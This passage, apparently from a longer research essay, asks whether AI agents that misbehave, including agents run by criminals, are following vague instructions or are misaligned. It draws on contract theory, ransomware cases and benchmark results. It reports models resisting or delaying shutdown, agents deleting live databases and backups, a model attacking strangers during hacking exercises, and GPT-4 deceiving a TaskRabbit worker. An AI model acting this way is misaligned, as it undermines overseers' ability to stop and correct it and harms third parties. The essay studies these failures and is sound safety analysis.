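The gaps themselves are unavoidable. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's objective to a contract. A complete contract would specify what a worker receives for every action in every possible circumstance. People rarely if ever write one, because they can't foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and courts couldn't verify some of the terms. Even a simple agreement to deliver peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

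Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that is rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. The robot knocks over a vase in its path, whereas a person paid only to move boxes would walk around it, expecting that breaking it would mean paying for it, losing future work or feeling ashamed. Their paper is about the rewards that designers build into AI systems, but an operator's typed instruction also specifies a result and leaves out most of the conditions.

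A criminal's instruction has the same gaps but fewer ways to fill them, because no court interprets it and the operator has good reason to keep most preferences secret. "Maximise payout" also rewards the one thing that is easy to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a car repair shop that pays mechanics for each completed repair, which encourages them to mislead customers about what needs repairing. The pay scheme explains this behaviour without assuming that the mechanics are misaligned.

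Omitting part of an instruction can greatly change how agents carry out harmless tasks. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One version specified everything, and the other six omitted or were vague about the goal, the context or the constraints. They ran five models in four agent programs, three times per version, for 20,160 runs in total. When the constraints were unclear or missing, the agents' task completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but their compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

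Part of this fall comes from the scoring, because Huang and colleagues score agents against the full set of constraints even when no one has told the agents about it. An agent can't obey an approval rule it hasn't been told about. But some of the constraints protected credentials or secret material, which a careful worker would leave alone without being told.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found similar behaviour in software maintenance. They wrote 2,208 instructions, none of them malicious, for 69 kinds of task, such as deleting old code branches, and varied how clearly each instruction identified the action and its target. The agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent. Ji and colleagues also cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent reportedly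 working on a test system deleted the live database and its backups. PocketOS lost much the same things as JadePuffer's victim, although no criminal was involved.

### Ransomware groups that apologised

Human criminals have this trouble with each other too. In many ransomware operations, a core group supplies the software and affiliates carry out the attacks. In May 2021, an attack with DarkSide's ransomware led the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline to take some of its systems offline. Three days later, in a statement that Krebs on Security (2021) reproduced, DarkSide said that it wanted to make money without causing problems for society, and that from then on it would check each company its partners wanted to encrypt. Fortune (2021) took the statement as a sign that an affiliate had carried out the attack.

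If DarkSide was telling the truth, the affiliate seems to have crossed a limit that had not been stated. DarkSide's promise to start checking targets suggests that it had not checked them before, so the affiliate may never have heard that pipelines were off limits. The affiliate may also have failed to foresee the disruption, since Colonial itself took systems offline to contain the attack. But DarkSide was suddenly attracting a lot of attention, which gave it a strong reason to blame a partner.

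LockBit, another ransomware group, already had a written rule against encrypting the systems of organisations where damage could lead to deaths, according to Security Affairs' *Lockbit apologized for the attack on the SickKids pediatric hospital*, when one of its affiliates attacked the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto in December 2022. LockBit apologised, offered a free decryptor and said it had blocked the affiliate for breaking its rules. The apology did little for the hospital, which was still assessing the decryptor when it reported that it had restored over 60% of its priority systems by 1 January.

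This affiliate probably knew the rule and did not expect LockBit to enforce it, though the affiliate might have thought that the attack would not endanger any patients. When Britain's National Crime Agency took control of LockBit's systems in February 2024, it found that the affiliate had never left. By then the affiliate had built 127 more attacks, entered 50 negotiations and received several ransoms, according to the agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. Attacks using LockBit's services targeted more than 100 hospitals and healthcare companies.

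It is doubtful that LockBit meant the rule, because it kept working with the affiliate it claimed to have expelled. It probably objected to the publicity more than to the attack. The affiliate's attack looks like persistence because it broke a stated limit, but LockBit may not have seriously minded it.

These cases show that human subordinates cause harms their bosses disown, but they support the reply less than they first seem to. The LockBit affiliate had a financial motive to ignore the rule, and clearer wording would not have removed that motive. If an AI agent read the same rule and attacked the hospital anyway, the comparison with people would suggest a worse problem than confusion about the rule.

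Harm to victims is also very poor evidence that an agent has escaped its operator's control, because a criminal who is indifferent to victims sets few limits for an agent to break. Such an operator might not object if an agent encrypted a hospital's records and patients died. Evidence that an agent has diverged from its operator's wishes has to involve something the operator cared about, such as a lost ransom or exposed keys. JadePuffer's second program kept its key recoverable, which is weak evidence that the operator cared about selling data back.

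### The dispute over shutdown

The most direct tests of whether vague instructions explain a model's behaviour come from a dispute about models that interfered with their own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews the main results. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models were told that requesting the next problem would shut down the machine. Some interfered with the shutdown and carried on.

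Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, thought it might have been unclear to the models which order took priority, because the user had asked for answers to all the problems and the shutdown made that impossible. In their version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in only 7% of 1,000 runs. This rose to 84% when the user warned of a possible shutdown and asked the model to allow it, and to 100% when the user added that this took precedence over every other instruction and explained how to comply. Telling the model that a newer one would replace it made no difference. The clearer instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

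They then removed the conflict by asking the models to shut down only after they had finished the maths. All three complied every time. This is a useful control, because a model that valued its own survival would have as much reason to avoid shutdown after finishing the task as before.

Palisade's later paper, by Schlatter and colleagues, tested 13 models and found that some shutdown avoidance remained. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A message asking them to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that they should shut down even if doing so interrupted the task left Grok 4 at 67%. An instruction that gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

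Clearer wording therefore removed nearly all of the behaviour, as the reply predicts. The last 2% is harder to interpret. Thorstad points out that the study used a single task in which nobody could suffer significant harm, and that one model accounted for most of the problem. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, so their explanation of how to comply might have removed the rest.

A participant in a one-week project organised by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated both experiments on o4-mini. The model avoided shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none of 100 with wording based on DeepMind's. With only 100 runs, the true rate for the second wording could still be as high as about 3%.

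One of Palisade's results fits the reply badly. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), most models were more likely to resist shutdown when Palisade moved the instruction to allow it from the user's message to the system prompt. Developers usually intend the system prompt to have more authority, so the instruction should have worked better there. The user's message may have had more influence because it came later or because it contained the task. If so, a limit can have too little effect even when an operator states it in the proper place.

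Palisade, like the other group, attributes the behaviour to unfinished tasks, and a desire to survive isn't needed to explain either group's results. The groups disagree mainly about how reliably an instruction can remove the behaviour.

### Stop orders that a model can check

A request to stop can also be fake, and a good agent should ignore it if it is. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave models a tool for checking whether a stop order came from their trusted operator. The researchers inserted six kinds of order at ten points in recordings of 150 software tasks and coding sessions, which made 63,000 tests across seven models. Overall, models failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks.

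They also ran a smaller test without the checking tool, and another in which they planted fake stop orders in files or search results. The table shows the results for one set of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, could check the order | Failed to stop, could not check | Stopped for a fake order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
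| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Claude Fable 5 seems to have kept working mostly because it doubted that the order to stop was real. It failed to stop in almost a quarter of the tests where it could not verify the order, and essentially never when it could. It also ignored all but one of the fake orders. Yet the same underlying model, as Mythos 5, attacked strangers during hacking exercises, so a model can evidently be reckless in pursuing a task and still almost always obey a direct order to stop.

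Some models confirmed that the order was genuine and still did not stop, so doubt doesn't explain every failure. This happened in roughly 300 of the 63,000 tests, or about 0.5%, judging by the percentages that Biyani and colleagues report. In one case, Kimi checked an order and then asked for a delay because it had not yet submitted its finished work. Some of the 300 may be clumsy mistakes, since models sometimes agreed to stop but chose the option that postpones stopping. When Kimi was ordered to stop because the budget was nearly exhausted, it made a different kind of mistake and read the order as a reason to hurry.

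These tests record only a model's immediate response to the order. They don't measure whether an instruction still works several steps later. In Anthropic's reruns, the scope reminder had lost much of its effect by then.

### Lessons from research on apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) warns against the kind of description that treats a model as wanting to survive because it keeps working after an order to stop. The paper, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming" (the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. The ape researchers reported impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee named Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee signed, he found that the trainers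 had been prompting it without realising.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in AI research. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Later accounts often omit that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser. The operator's instructions are likewise missing from many of the criminal cases.

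They are also sceptical of the early shutdown experiments. Suppose someone tells a model to recommend dessert A but adds that dessert B is better. Nobody would call the model a threat to humanity for wavering between the two. They argue that a model ordered both to finish its problems and to shut down is wavering in the same way, and that only the story makes it sound menacing.

The comparison is fair for versions of the test that didn't specify which order took priority, but not when an instruction explicitly ranks one order above the other. It also leaves out the damage an agent can do by wavering about whether to stop deleting databases.

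Their practical advice is to report how often a behaviour occurs, include control conditions and avoid words that attribute intentions without good reason. Several later experiments do the first two. DeepMind's test with the conflict removed is a proper control, as are the fully specified tasks in *AM-Bench*. But the field as a whole still needed much better evidence when Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated the quality of the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible", which is not a probability estimate. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory.

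The criminal incidents are even weaker evidence because there are few of them, security companies chose which to publish, and nobody knows how many similar agents did nothing surprising. The DeepSeek agent's switch to n8n and JadePuffer's comment about a backup are both single events. They show that an agent can behave this way under some instruction, but not whether the cause was a stable tendency, an accident or an unseen order.

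### The developer's limits

Operators set limits on a model through their instructions, but developers also train models to avoid causing harm, and a vague instruction doesn't cancel that training. If a model trained this way fills a gap in its instructions with a harmful means, it has a defect, no matter what the operator left out.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would agree. They regard badly specified objectives as routine and largely unavoidable, but they still call an AI misaligned whenever it acts on an objective that differs from the true welfare of the relevant people. They treat incomplete objectives as a cause of misalignment rather than a harmless alternative to it. Uuk and colleagues similarly count it as a loss of control if developers can no longer rely on a system to interpret commands sensibly or to do what people probably want.

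This argument is strongest when the user is honest. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simple requests with unstated requirements. The best model passed only 48.3% of them. A human assistant would probably miss some of these requirements too, but the agents could have discovered them by exploring their surroundings.

Ji and colleagues found a more worrying result when they varied how much damage a mistake could do. Some instructions placed the work on a contained system, and others on a shared or live one where nobody could undo an error. The difference barely affected whether agents went ahead. People usually check an unclear instruction more carefully when a mistake would do more damage. In the example of the three extortion plans, even a rough guess at the unmentioned harm was enough to rule out the disastrous one. An agent that is as ready to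 act on a live database as on a test copy either isn't making such guesses or isn't acting on them.

The argument is less useful for criminal cases, because a developer that prohibits extortion objects to it whether the user or the agent chose the means. Some criminals also use models altered to remove their restraint, and whoever altered them is then responsible for the failure.

Tests with no criminal operator make it easier to see how training influences the way a model fills gaps in its instructions. In AISI's simulated hacking tasks, models given similar incomplete instructions behaved very differently, and a sentence missing from the instructions can't explain that difference.

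### Limits that the agent has read

Underspecification can't explain why an agent disobeys an instruction it was given. Grok 4 usually avoided shutdown even when asked to allow it, Mythos 5 often continued its attack a few turns after being reminded of its scope, and agents in Li and colleagues' scenarios broke written rules whether or not they were ordered to succeed.

Defenders of the reply can answer that an operator may state a limit without saying how important it is, so an agent with two conflicting orders has to guess which matters more. This is a good answer for the maths problems, where both orders asked the model to do something and neither was obviously more important, but a poor one for prohibitions. The only purpose of a prohibition is to rule out some ways of reaching a goal, so it would be useless if it stopped applying whenever the goal required breaking it. LockBit's rule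 about hospitals, for example, would be useless if it applied only to hospitals that couldn't pay.

An agent can also read a rule without applying it, which would make the violation a mistake. This is plausible when the rule is buried in a long document, but not when the agent has just restated it in its own reasoning.

The reply is also in tension with itself, because it argues that nobody can list every limit and then recommends adding one more sentence. DeepMind's researchers found a sentence that worked after they had seen the problem and read the model's reasoning about it. That sentence would not stop an agent from inventing a colleague or deleting a stranger's account. An operator can write the right prohibition only after thinking of the harmful means, and open-ended goals are dangerous because the agent may think of those means first.

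An operator could add a general rule, such as not to do anything the operator would object to. This might help a lot, especially with an agent that doesn't consider whether the operator would object until someone raises the question. But the agent would still have to predict those objections, using the same judgement that failed without the rule.

The agent could also ask the user about anything the instructions leave out. Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to every question their agents asked would have rescued some unfinished work but would not have prevented most of the constraint violations, probably because an agent doesn't ask about a missing limit it hasn't noticed. Criminals make the problem worse by turning off confirmations or forbidding questions, so the agent has to settle every doubt alone.

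### Harm without aims of its own

Another response is that the agent was only following instructions, but that this doesn't make it much safer. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) argues that self-preserving behaviour comes from instrumental convergence in systems that pursue a goal, have tools and understand their situation, rather than from a survival instinct. If an agent can reach harmful subgoals from an ordinary task, it can cause the harms that people fear from misalignment without any hidden aim.

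Summerfield and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that a model capable of causing harm is a risk even if it has no tendency to do so. But they think this is a different kind of risk, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. They would find scheming considerably less worrying if it turned out to be a form of following instructions.

This is reassuring only if the person giving the instructions wants to prevent the harm. A shop owner who learns that an agent has fixed prices can tell it to stop, but an extortionist who learns that an agent has found a better way to frighten a hospital may be pleased. For the victims of crime, an obedient and inventive agent may be worse than one with aims of its own, because those aims might conflict with the criminal's.

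Even with an honest operator, an agent can act for many hours before anyone tells it to stop, as happened in AISI's test. A correction helps only if someone notices the problem and the agent hasn't yet done anything irreversible.

The source of the harmful subgoal still matters. If an agent avoids shutdown only to finish a task, it should accept shutdown once the task is over, as the models did in DeepMind's control. An agent with a lasting aim would carry it into the next task and might have a reason to hide it. The criminal cases give no evidence of such an aim, but *ShutdownMod* might not detect one. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goals given in the task, and that an agent would appear fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never ordering a shutdown.

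Chin's argument is therefore right about the possible harm, but it doesn't show that an agent has diverged from its operator.

### What would count against each side

Researchers could test most of these disagreements by experiment. The table lists some changes they could make to a task and the results that would count against each side.

| Change to the task | Against blaming vague instructions | Against seeing misalignment |
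|---|---|---|
| State the limit, say that it outranks the goal and leave a permitted route open | The agent restates the limit correctly, then breaks it | The agent respects it throughout a long task |
| Prohibit one harmful means | The agent switches to a similar harm | The agent avoids similar harms too |
| Offer a harmless plan that serves the goal equally well | The agent still picks the harmful plan | The agent picks the harmless plan |
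| Give skilled people the same vague order | They hold back far more often than the agent | They choose the same means about as often |
| Change only what the agent itself stands to lose | Its choices change | Its choices stay the same |

The comparison with people would be particularly useful, because the reply assumes that anyone would respond to a vague order in this way. Researchers could give professional security testers the same prompt as the agents and see how many deceive a stranger. The testers would know that they could lose their jobs or go to prison, and such penalties help fill the gaps in human contracts. If the testers behaved better than the agents only because of these penalties, the agents' fault would be a lack of incentives rather than of understanding.

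*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a version of the last test in the table. A model compares the same performance figures in two roles, as a deployed system facing replacement and as the candidate to replace it. If it recommends itself in both roles, vague instructions are a poor explanation, because the evidence and the question haven't changed. But the model may be arguing for whichever side it was assigned rather than trying to preserve itself. A neutral third role would help to distinguish these explanations.

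All of these tests can be run without a criminal, but a criminal's records could settle a particular case. The most useful record would be a message in which the operator objects to something the agent has done, along with the agent's next few actions. These would help show whether the agent crossed a limit only because the operator hadn't stated it, or persists even after an objection.
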